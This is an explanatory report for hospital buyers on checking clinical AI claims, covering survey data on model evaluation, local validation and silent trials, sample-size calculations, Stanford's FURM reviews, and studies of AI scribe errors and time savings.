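A randomised trial found that one of the main functions the networks had bought, using AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the reading list, had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested it on X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff in the UK, and they advise against using AI to reorder reading lists in this setting. The AI's result differed from the radiologist's report on 28,261 X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them.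 AI might therefore help in another role, such as prompting a second look, but that would need its own test.

The English panels had scored bids on clinical effectiveness well before this trial's results came out. Adoption has continued since. AI now supports one in three chest X-rays in England, across 64 trusts, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). In June 2026 the government allocated £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, according to The Independent's *£20m artificial intelligence tech ‘will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions’* (2026).

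### What American hospitals say they check

The United States has no comparable national programme, so the broadest evidence comes from surveys. ONC found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy using local data, and 74% said they had done the same for bias. Fewer said they had evaluated most or all of their models.

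| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy for at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated accuracy for most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated bias for at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated bias for most or all models | 44% | 57% |

A better-known study of the 2023 survey (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) seems to contradict the first and third rows. According to MedTech Dive, it found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study probably counted only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, use that cut-off for the 2024 survey and describe the 2023 figure as the share that evaluated "consistently". *Adoption of Machine Learning in US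 Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* applies the same cut-off to the 2023 data and gets 62.6% and 45%.

Many of the hospitals in the 39% had checked some of their models for accuracy, but news reports left out this qualification and made it sound as if they had never checked any.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported some evaluation for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 15% and 21% answered "don't know". Only about 3% and 5% said they had evaluated nothing. If the other answers were right, the true share that had checked accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 97%. The survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested the models, the test results probably have little influence on what the hospital buys.

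The survey also collected little detail. A hospital could count an evaluation that used data from elsewhere in its health system. The question didn't cover whether the evaluation came before the purchase, who ran it or whether the model passed. Nong and colleagues warned that excitement about AI and concern about bias may have led hospitals to overstate their evaluation. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, and ONC weighted the answers to represent the rest.

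UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarises a newer survey that does cover testing before use. A centre at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS collected the answers. Of the organisations surveyed, 92% evaluate outside vendors' AI tools before deploying them, but only 44% have a dedicated testing platform, and 63% call their AI strategy developing or ad hoc. The tests range from formal protocols to limited pilots.

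The survey covered only "more than two dozen" leaders. If there were 25, then 92% is 23 people, and the true share among similar organisations could plausibly be from 74% to 99%. UPMC has built a platform for testing AI tools, which it promotes alongside the results, so it benefits if other health systems worry about their own testing.

### Unequal buyers

Hospitals differ greatly in their capacity to evaluate what they buy. ONC's 2024 figures show larger gaps between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems than between small and large hospitals. The last two columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

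| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Evaluated accuracy for most or all models | Evaluated bias for most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Uses the market-leading EHR | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another EHR | 50% | 52% | 45% |

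Multiplying the first two columns suggests that roughly 15% of independent hospitals used predictive AI and had checked the accuracy of most of it, compared with 65% of hospitals in systems. A small hospital in a system can presumably rely on its parent's committee and data specialists, while an independent one has to find its own. The gap in accuracy checks also widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share that checked rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

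Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources can either use AI tools they can't validate or avoid AI and miss any benefit. In McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong adds that these hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. Nong suggests technical help like that from the regional extension centres, which the government funded to help hospitals and clinics install EHRs. England has a similar divide, and Evans and colleagues warn that short-term AI funding favours hospitals that already have the necessary infrastructure and staff.

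The existing EHR vendor also strongly influences what hospitals buy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey, in which 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, hospitals with an Epic EHR were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use each type. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Epic's customers were 39 points more likely than others to get some of it from their EHR developer.

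This influence is strongest when a tool works inside the EHR. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients in the online portal, 77% got it only from their EHR developer. Of those that used it to read medical images, 73% got it only from other sources. The market for generative AI is more open, and 85% of the hospitals that used it had at least one tool from a third party.

Convenience may explain much of this, because a tool already in the EHR needs no new connection. Hospitals that use Epic, the market-leading EHR, were still far more likely than others in ONC's survey to have evaluated their models. That may be because many of them are larger and richer, since ONC didn't adjust these figures for other differences between hospitals.

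Everson and colleagues used the 2024 survey to look at whether hospitals evaluated most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, evaluated them for bias, and monitored them after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI in their EHR and another 40% planned to start within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it. Some of the more thorough hospitals may have been waiting until they knew how to test generative AI.

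## Testing a tool on the buyer's own data before use

A hospital can check a vendor's accuracy figure by running the tool on its own patients before staff rely on it. This test, called local validation, usually starts with stored records. It then moves to live data, with the output hidden from staff, and finally to a small pilot in which staff act on the output. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends much the same order for models that will influence care. It also recommends basing the amount of testing on how widely a hospital will use the model and how much harm a mistake could cause.

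| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective run | Past records with known outcomes, and a way to run the model on them | Ranking, calibration and the number of alerts at each threshold | Faults in the live data feed, and any effect on care |
| Silent trial | A working link to the live record system, and enough time to collect cases | Accuracy and alert numbers on data as they arrive | How staff respond, and whether patients benefit |
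| Limited pilot | Trained staff, an agreed response to alerts and a comparison group | Changes in what staff do and how quickly | Rare harms, and usually any effect on deaths |

Buyers usually still need these tests, even when there is published research. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and found subgroup analyses in 20, measures of workflow in 13 and formal economic evaluations in four. They had selected papers that mentioned topics such as trials, implementation or costs, so these analyses are probably even rarer in the wider literature.

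### Running the model on past patients

The hospital should begin by writing down what counts as a case, when the condition begins and how early an alert must come to be useful, so that it can't later pick whichever definition gives the best result. Testing the tool against the vendor's definition shows whether the vendor's figure holds locally, but testing it against the definition clinicians would act on is a better guide to whether the tool is worth having. The hospital can use the same set of scores for both tests.

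Someone then has to match every input the model uses to a field in the hospital's records. The model may use temperatures in Celsius when the hospital stores them in Fahrenheit, or a single code for a blood test that the hospital's laboratories file under four codes. Someone also has to decide how to handle blank fields. When a patient's oxygen supply was missing from the record, Dutta and colleagues entered "room air", which assumes the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. They also checked 35 patient records by hand to confirm that their database queries and sepsis definitions worked.

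The model should score past patients using only what staff could have known at the time. This is hard because a database may store a lab result under the time the blood was drawn. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30, the model may then get the result 90 minutes earlier than it would in live use. If the vendor insists on running the model, the hospital can send the inputs and withhold the outcomes until it receives the scores.

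Once it has the scores, the hospital checks their accuracy and calibration, both overall and by age, sex, race, language and site. It should also check combinations such as Hispanic men, because a problem in that group may not show up in the averages for all Hispanic patients or all men.

### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the condition, not the number of patients scored. The usual formula is:

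n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 cases. If 2.2% of visits involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, the hospital has to score about 16,800 visits to find that many cases.

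A large health system could collect 369 sepsis cases in a few weeks. Small hospitals would take much longer. The nine hospitals studied by Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, a federal category for small rural hospitals, which had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, the two together would need about 20 months to reach 369. Accepting a margin of 10 points would cut the number of cases needed to a quarter, which they could collect in about five months, but a measured sensitivity of 60% would then be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 50% to 70%.

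Even large hospital systems can have too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely in some patient subgroups. Of the 5,832 sepsis cases across all nine hospitals, 209 were in Asian patients and 36 were in patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. If the measured sensitivity were 60%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the 209 cases and 16 for the 36.

Other measures need fewer cases. For PPV, n is the number of flagged patients, so estimating a PPV of 20% to within 5 points takes 246 alerts. A model with 60% sensitivity would produce that many after about 82 cases. A rough check on calibration needs fewer still. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, calculated that 176 patients, about 35 of them cases, would show whether the total number of events was within roughly a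 third of the number predicted. A small hospital could learn within a few months that a model's predicted risks are far too high or that most of its alerts are false, long before it can estimate precisely how many cases the model misses.

### Setting the threshold and the result that stops the purchase

Vendors usually suggest a threshold, but they don't know how many nurses will be free to answer the alerts. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* points out that standard accuracy measures assume staff can act on every prediction, when a nursing team may have time for only a handful a day. It recommends measuring a model's performance on its highest-ranked patients, up to the number staff can see. If a team can assess 12 extra patients a day, the hospital should find the threshold that produces about 12 alerts on a typical day, check how many alerts it produces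 on busy days, and judge the model by its sensitivity and PPV at that threshold.

The extra work created by lowering a threshold is easy to underestimate. Based on the figures Dutta and colleagues report, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases would have flagged about 100 visits a day across the nine hospitals. A lower threshold of 9, which caught 82%, would have flagged about 250. On average, staff would assess five patients for each case found at the higher threshold and nearly nine at the lower one. However, the extra 150 assessments a day would find only about eight more cases, or one for every 19 patients assessed. A hospital that knows this might prefer to use the nurses' time for something else.

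Staff capacity limits how many alerts a hospital can answer. Even if nurses have time to answer every alert, it still needs to check that the model has a positive net benefit at the threshold the hospital has chosen.

A hospital should also decide, before seeing any results, what would stop the purchase. McLeod Health set no numerical target for its scribe pilot, and its clinicians were already using the product by the time the results arrived. Suppose a hospital decides to reject a sepsis model if its sensitivity is below 50% at 12 alerts a day. If the model catches 60% of 369 cases, the confidence interval runs from 55% to 65% and the model passes. With only 50 cases, the same 60% gives an interval from 46% to 74%, and the hospital can't tell whether the model meets the threshold. It therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do if the result is unclear, such as extending the test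 for a fixed period. Otherwise, a committee that has spent months on a product will probably treat an unclear result as a pass.

### Silent trials

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how evaluators at Stanford Health Care use the silent trial to check that the model processes its inputs correctly, that inputs and scores resemble those in the retrospective run, and that neither changes during the trial. A sudden drop in scores might mean that patients are healthier, or that a laboratory has renamed a test and the model now receives a blank value.

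Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model scored 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024, with results grouped by month. The model was in-house rather than purchased, but a buyer could use the same trial design. Every admission has a length of stay, so each one provided an outcome to compare with the prediction, whereas a trial of the same size for a condition that affects 2% of patients would include about 21 cases.

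*The silent trial* lists what a hospital needs to run a silent trial, including enough patients, people who understand AI, somewhere to store the data and the model, and a senior clinician willing to find money and argue for the project. The hospital also needs time to get research approval. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the US typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must also decide whether the tool is a medical device.

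The hospital should also confirm that it can retrieve the scores. Epic's end-of-life model recalculated its scores daily at Stanford, but Lu and colleagues could not extract past scores, so they used a single day's scores for each department they studied.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in method and that hospitals have no formal guidance on running them. A vendor's statement that its tool "passed a silent trial" elsewhere therefore means little without the protocol.

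After a poor result, the hospital doesn't have to abandon the tool. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) suggests recalibrating the model, changing the threshold or the group of patients it covers, testing further or postponing its introduction. If the hospital adjusts the model to fit its trial data, it then needs to test the adjusted version on new patients, because almost any model will look better on the data used to tune it.

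### Pilots with a comparison group

Only a live pilot can show what staff do with the alerts, but it also makes accuracy harder to measure. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help, and nurses prevent 15 of those cases. The PPV (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) appears to fall from 30% to 15%, even though the alerts worked as intended. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that hospitals can mistake this effect for a failing model. They recommend comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alerts, ideally with random assignment.

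If randomisation isn't possible, the hospital can introduce the tool on different wards in different months and compare wards that have it with those still waiting. It can also compare patients who score just above the threshold with those just below. With a threshold of 40, patients scoring 39 and 41 should be similar, but only those scoring 41 trigger an alert. The hospital can learn little from that comparison about patients who score 80, who may be so obviously ill that the alert adds nothing. Interviews and observation can help explain a disappointing result, for instance by revealing that nurses have found a way to dismiss alerts without reading them.

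A pilot is rarely large enough to show an effect on deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 15% to 13%, a randomised trial would need about 4,700 sepsis patients in each group. The nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study could supply them in about nine months, while the two critical access hospitals would need more than 40 years. Most pilots should therefore measure something the alert affects more directly, such as the time to antibiotics, and possible harms, such as antibiotics given to people without an infection. The choice of staff also matters. McLeod's pilot admitted only physicians who already documented efficiently, so it could not show how other physicians would do.

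### When the vendor trains the model on the buyer's data

When a vendor retrains a model on the buyer's records, the published figure no longer describes the model the hospital is buying. Epic offers this option for its second sepsis model. Its results from three other health systems were evidence that its method could produce a good model, but Mass General Brigham had to test its own version to learn whether the method had worked there.

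That test has to use patients who weren't in the model's training data. Dutta and colleagues tested their model on patients who arrived more than nine months after the training period ended. Every later retraining produces another model that the hospital has to test.

Retraining also takes far more data than testing. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits, which its two critical access hospitals would have needed ten years to collect on their own. The two hospitals instead used a model trained on the whole system's patients, and it ranked their patients as well as everyone else's, with an AUROC of 0.89. An independent hospital of the same size would probably have to accept the vendor's standard version.

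A model trained on local records can also learn local mistakes. Sepsis-3 relies on cultures and antibiotics, so if a hospital's doctors often overlook sepsis in elderly patients with confusion, the hospital will label those patients as not having sepsis, and the model will learn not to flag them. A local test using the same definition would then count these missed cases as correct predictions. Clinicians could look for missed cases by reviewing a sample of unflagged patients who later became seriously ill.

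The vendor may refuse to train the model until the hospital has signed a contract. In that case the hospital needs the right to withdraw if the local test goes badly.

### Local tests that affected decisions

Few published local tests outside sepsis report what the hospital did with the results. Lu and colleagues' audit, one of the most detailed, compared Epic's end-of-life model with one Stanford had built. Both models estimate the risk of death within a year, and Stanford wanted to know which patients doctors should talk to about their wishes for future care.

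The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year and counted each "no" as a case, because waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit. Among hospital medicine patients, Epic's model flagged 11% of patients and caught 20% of the cases, while Stanford's flagged 38% and caught 69%. The share of flagged patients who were cases was similar, at 76% for Epic's model and 80% for Stanford's.

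The comparison somewhat favours Stanford's model. The team used a threshold of 45% for Epic's model and 25% for Stanford's, and a lower threshold would have let Epic's model catch more patients. Doctors could also see the Stanford model's flag in the health record when they judged whether a patient's death would surprise them, and one said he occasionally consulted it. But the threshold doesn't explain the poor calibration of Epic's model, which predicted 53 deaths among 305 patients, while doctors identified 133 whose death would not surprise them. Some of that gap may be the doctors' pessimism, because the 133 reflects their expectations rather than actual deaths.

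The audit also found that, among cancer inpatients, Epic's model caught 27% of all cases but only 2 of 22 among Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other", and none of the 13 men in that group. The overall results did not show this gap. The numbers are small, but a hospital would want to investigate before using the model to decide which patients are offered a conversation about dying.

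Each department's audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time, spread over eight to ten months. Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat it in 75 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. The doctors spent less than eight hours per department answering, and organising gifts of chocolate for them took 24 hours. After seeing the results, all ten clinicians and programme leaders surveyed said that overall and subgroup accuracy would affect their decision to use a model. Their answers are weaker evidence than a changed purchase would be, because they only stated an intention and several of them were co-authors.

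Stanford's wider review process has produced clearer decisions. Every AI tool proposed for use at Stanford Health Care must go through a FURM assessment, short for fair, useful and reliable AI models. Evaluators first define the problem, simulate the tool's benefits, project its costs and interview staff and patient representatives about ethical concerns. If the tool still looks worthwhile, they plan the technical work, then the silent trial, live evaluation and monitoring. Callahan and colleagues report the first six assessments:

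| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Could pay for itself | Advanced to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding narrowed arteries in the limbs | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |
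| Improving records and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |

A vendor's accuracy figure would not have revealed the problems with the heart attack tool or the cancer proposal. The heart attack tool failed because it would help too few patients to justify its cost. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow. Over one year, that would be more than $1,300 per patient for the heart attack tool and less than $6 per patient for the billing tool. The cancer proposal required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients, and might have succeeded if it had covered more types of cancer.

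*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticizes Stanford's FURM assessment for reaching a go or no-go decision without a specific test of the model's performance. Evaluators do plan accuracy tests under FURM, but the criticism is fair in that FURM sets no standard pass mark. Stanford could fix this by adding a stopping rule to each assessment.

The simulation software, APLUS, is free and open source. The user enters the model's accuracy, the staff's capacity and the value of each outcome, and the program sends simulated patients through the workflow. If a model flags 20 patients a day for a clinic that can see only five, the simulation shows how much of the theoretical benefit remains. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* also recommends simulation, so that emergency departments can drop an unpromising product before spending more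 on it. If a hospital enters the vendor's sensitivity and that figure is too high, the simulated benefit will be too high as well, so it makes sense to rerun the simulation with the results of the local test.

### Can small hospitals afford it?

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that every hospital should test a model before using it and keep repeating the test. Researchers often choose outside datasets for their availability rather than their similarity to the places where hospitals will use the model. Many models also rely on information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order, and this varies more between hospitals than patients' biology does. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham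 and Mumbai.

Si and colleagues still consider external validation essential for any tool used beyond the place that developed it, because it shows whether the relationships a model has learned hold elsewhere. A buyer can combine the two positions by using outside results to rule out weak products cheaply, then running the local study that Van Calster and colleagues recommend to decide whether to buy one of those that remain.

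The more serious objection is that many hospitals can't do the work. Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote the FURM paper, the end-of-life audit and the argument for recurring local validation, and few hospitals have a data science team like Stanford's. Even that team can complete only about one stage of a FURM assessment a month. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that other institutions may find it harder to get the help they need from their finance departments. General guidance doesn't solve the problem. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* that 18 of 19 governance frameworks called for validation or evaluation, but 17 scored three or less out of seven on whether an organisation could put them into practice.

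Local validation is limited by the number of cases as well as by money. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases in half a year can't measure sensitivity precisely for its patients as a whole, let alone for each ethnic group, however many staff it hires. It therefore can't use local validation to assess fairness robustly, as Youssef and colleagues say is possible.

Hospitals could share the test instead. At the rate seen in the two critical access hospitals, ten similar hospitals would collect 369 sepsis cases in about four months. Stanford's team has offered to help other institutions through a proposed national network of testing laboratories, but hospitals that already share an EHR could start by using a common protocol and pooling their results. They would need to report each site's result alongside the average, because the average could mask a problem at one hospital, such as a badly mapped laboratory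 code.

Each hospital would still have to check its own data feed and count its own alerts, but neither task requires many cases. A small hospital could run the tool silently for a few weeks to see whether the inputs arrive correctly and how many alerts its nurses would receive. The pooled study would provide an estimate of how many of those alerts are likely to be right.

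## Checking claims for generative tools: error rates and time saved

A hospital can test a sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, but a visit note has no such outcome to check against. Two doctors who hear the same consultation will write different but acceptable notes, so a reviewer has to decide which differences matter and how much harm each could do.

Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. If a patient says she stopped her blood thinner two weeks ago because of nosebleeds, a note that leaves this out still reads well. The product may also change after the test. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, warn that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so it may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2.

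### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. A hallucination is content that the model invents. In September 2024 the company settled with Texas attorney general Ken Paxton over allegations that it had overstated the accuracy of its product, which at least four major Texas hospitals used (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*).

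The state considered the advertised rates likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, Healthcare Dive reported. For five years, the company must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor measure its products' performance. It must also tell customers about the products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses. The state did not publish an error rate of its own, so hospitals still didn't know the true figure.

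Measuring such a rare error takes an enormous sample. If 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain none is:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. A reviewer who checks that many summaries and finds no severe errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked gives approximately this upper limit. If the reviewer found one severe error, the same claim would require a sample of about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

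A hospital that checks 1,000 summaries and finds no severe errors has shown only that the severe error rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000. Casting doubt on the claim is much easier than confirming it. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing a severe error, so finding even one would be a good reason to question the vendor.

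Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of them would contain a severe error. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random, used a second AI to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent those to a physician. The physician would not see errors that the second AI missed. If that AI caught only one severe error in five, the true rate would be five times the measured one. A buyer would need to know how many summaries the company sampled, what it counted as severe, and how many known errors the second AI could find. Even with those answers, a hallucination rate doesn't count important information missing from the summaries.

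### How often scribes make mistakes

Audits of AI scribes usually count a wider range of errors and find them far more often. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these remaining errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

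Many errors involved allergies or medicines. Two of the three products invented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the rate fell to 24.8%. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample. Fox works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, so he has an interest in buyers wanting this kind of check.

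The count depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. The harsher of the two models accepted 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors when told to refute any it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to be lenient. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The physician also reviewed nine proposed errors that the models had rejected and considered all nine genuine, so the headline figure of 31.3% reflects a strict standard of proof.

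An error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In a vendor-affiliated study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. A vendor could therefore advertise the lower figure and a critic could quote the higher one for the same notes.

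A buyer also needs to know how often people make the same mistakes as the tool. Another vendor's study reported hallucinations in 31% of the notes its AI wrote and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. Either physicians often include made-up information, or the reviewers counted ordinary clinical shorthand as hallucination.

Ontario's government tested AI scribes from 20 vendors on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 made mistakes. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports incomplete notes or omissions for only 30% of vendors, presumably because it counts a narrower category. The province approved all 20, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026)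 concluded that the province had not evaluated them adequately. Two consultations are too few to estimate an error rate or rank 20 products, but enough to show that every product needed a closer look. The tests covered versions available up to summer 2025, and newer ones may do better.

AI scribes also make errors in real patients' records. Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health services, found wrong drug names and diagnoses, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

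### How much time scribes save

Time is easier to measure than accuracy, because EHR software logs how long clinicians spend writing notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe. At the University of Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe called Abridge in one of three waves. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke try two products in turn.

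The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not.

| Study | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 9.5% less with Nabla than in the control group; no significant change with DAX | Scores about 7% better than in the control group |
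| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less a day, after removing outliers | Significantly lower |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 3 minutes less a day with product B than with product A | Lower with both products, but no group went without a scribe |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled appointments | Not measured |

The UCLA trial shows why a control group matters. With Nabla, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell by 18 seconds among physicians without a scribe, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds. McLeod Health's pilot found a fall of 48 seconds per appointment but had no control group. If times there would also have fallen by about 18 seconds without the tool, that would explain more than a third of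 the reduction.

Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each. Nabla's headline, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), is accurate, but a buyer might imagine a larger gain.

Microsoft's claim is harder to reconcile with the trial. When it announced Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX Copilot, in March 2025, it said clinicians had reported in a survey that they saved five minutes per encounter. The UCLA control group spent less than four and a half minutes on each note. The surveyed clinicians might have saved time on other tasks too, but they may also have overestimated the time the scribe saved.

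Publicity can also inflate a trial's result. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports a saving of 30 minutes a day for the Wisconsin trial. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the estimate before removing outliers as 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes.

Spending less time on notes did not reliably reduce after-hours work. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in work outside scheduled hours, and the reduction in Wisconsin was no longer significant once the researchers excluded outliers. Total EHR time in the five centres fell by 13 minutes, less than the 16 minutes saved on documentation. Clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes or answering messages.

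The financial gain was also small: adopters in the five centres each brought in an estimated $167 more a month from visits, at Medicare rates, while McLeod had projected $2,629. The methods differ, but a hospital that budgets for McLeod's figure is taking a considerable risk. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved more time, about 27 minutes per 8 hours of appointments, but a hospital can't assume that reluctant users would save as much if pushed to use one more often.

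Savings also depend on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that physicians in one emergency department spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's note with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians with virtual human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced the cost of those scribes by $4.4 million. A hospital that already pays for human scribes may save money by switching to AI, but its doctors may spend longer on notes.

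The evidence on burnout is encouraging but less certain than some reports suggest. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, whose burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, and people who volunteer for a new tool may feel better for a month whether or not it helps. The randomised trials also found improvements, but participants knew whether they had a scribe when they answered the surveys. In the Wisconsin trial, professional fulfilment, the other main measure, did not improve significantly. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, gives a range of effects on burnout that a new setting could expect, which includes no effect.

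These studies provide less information about errors. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. Physician surveys miss any mistakes that the physicians didn't notice.

### Testing the notes on local conversations

A hospital can measure errors itself by recording visits, with patients' consent, and comparing the tool's notes with the recordings. It should choose visits at random from the clinics that will use the tool, and collect a separate set of difficult visits, such as telephone calls and visits with an interpreter. Mixing the two sets would make the error rate depend on how many difficult visits the hospital added. If 20 of 200 random notes contain a serious error, the measured rate is 10% and the true rate is plausibly between 7% and 15%.

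Next, a clinician should prepare the scoring guide by listening to the recording and listing the facts a safe note must contain, before anyone reads a note. Reviewers can then mark each fact as correct, wrong or missing, and look separately for anything the tool invented. They also grade the harm each error could do. In the blood thinner example, a missing line about nosebleeds might be minor on its own, but a note that lists the drug as current could lead a doctor to base other prescriptions on a medicine the patient no longer takes.

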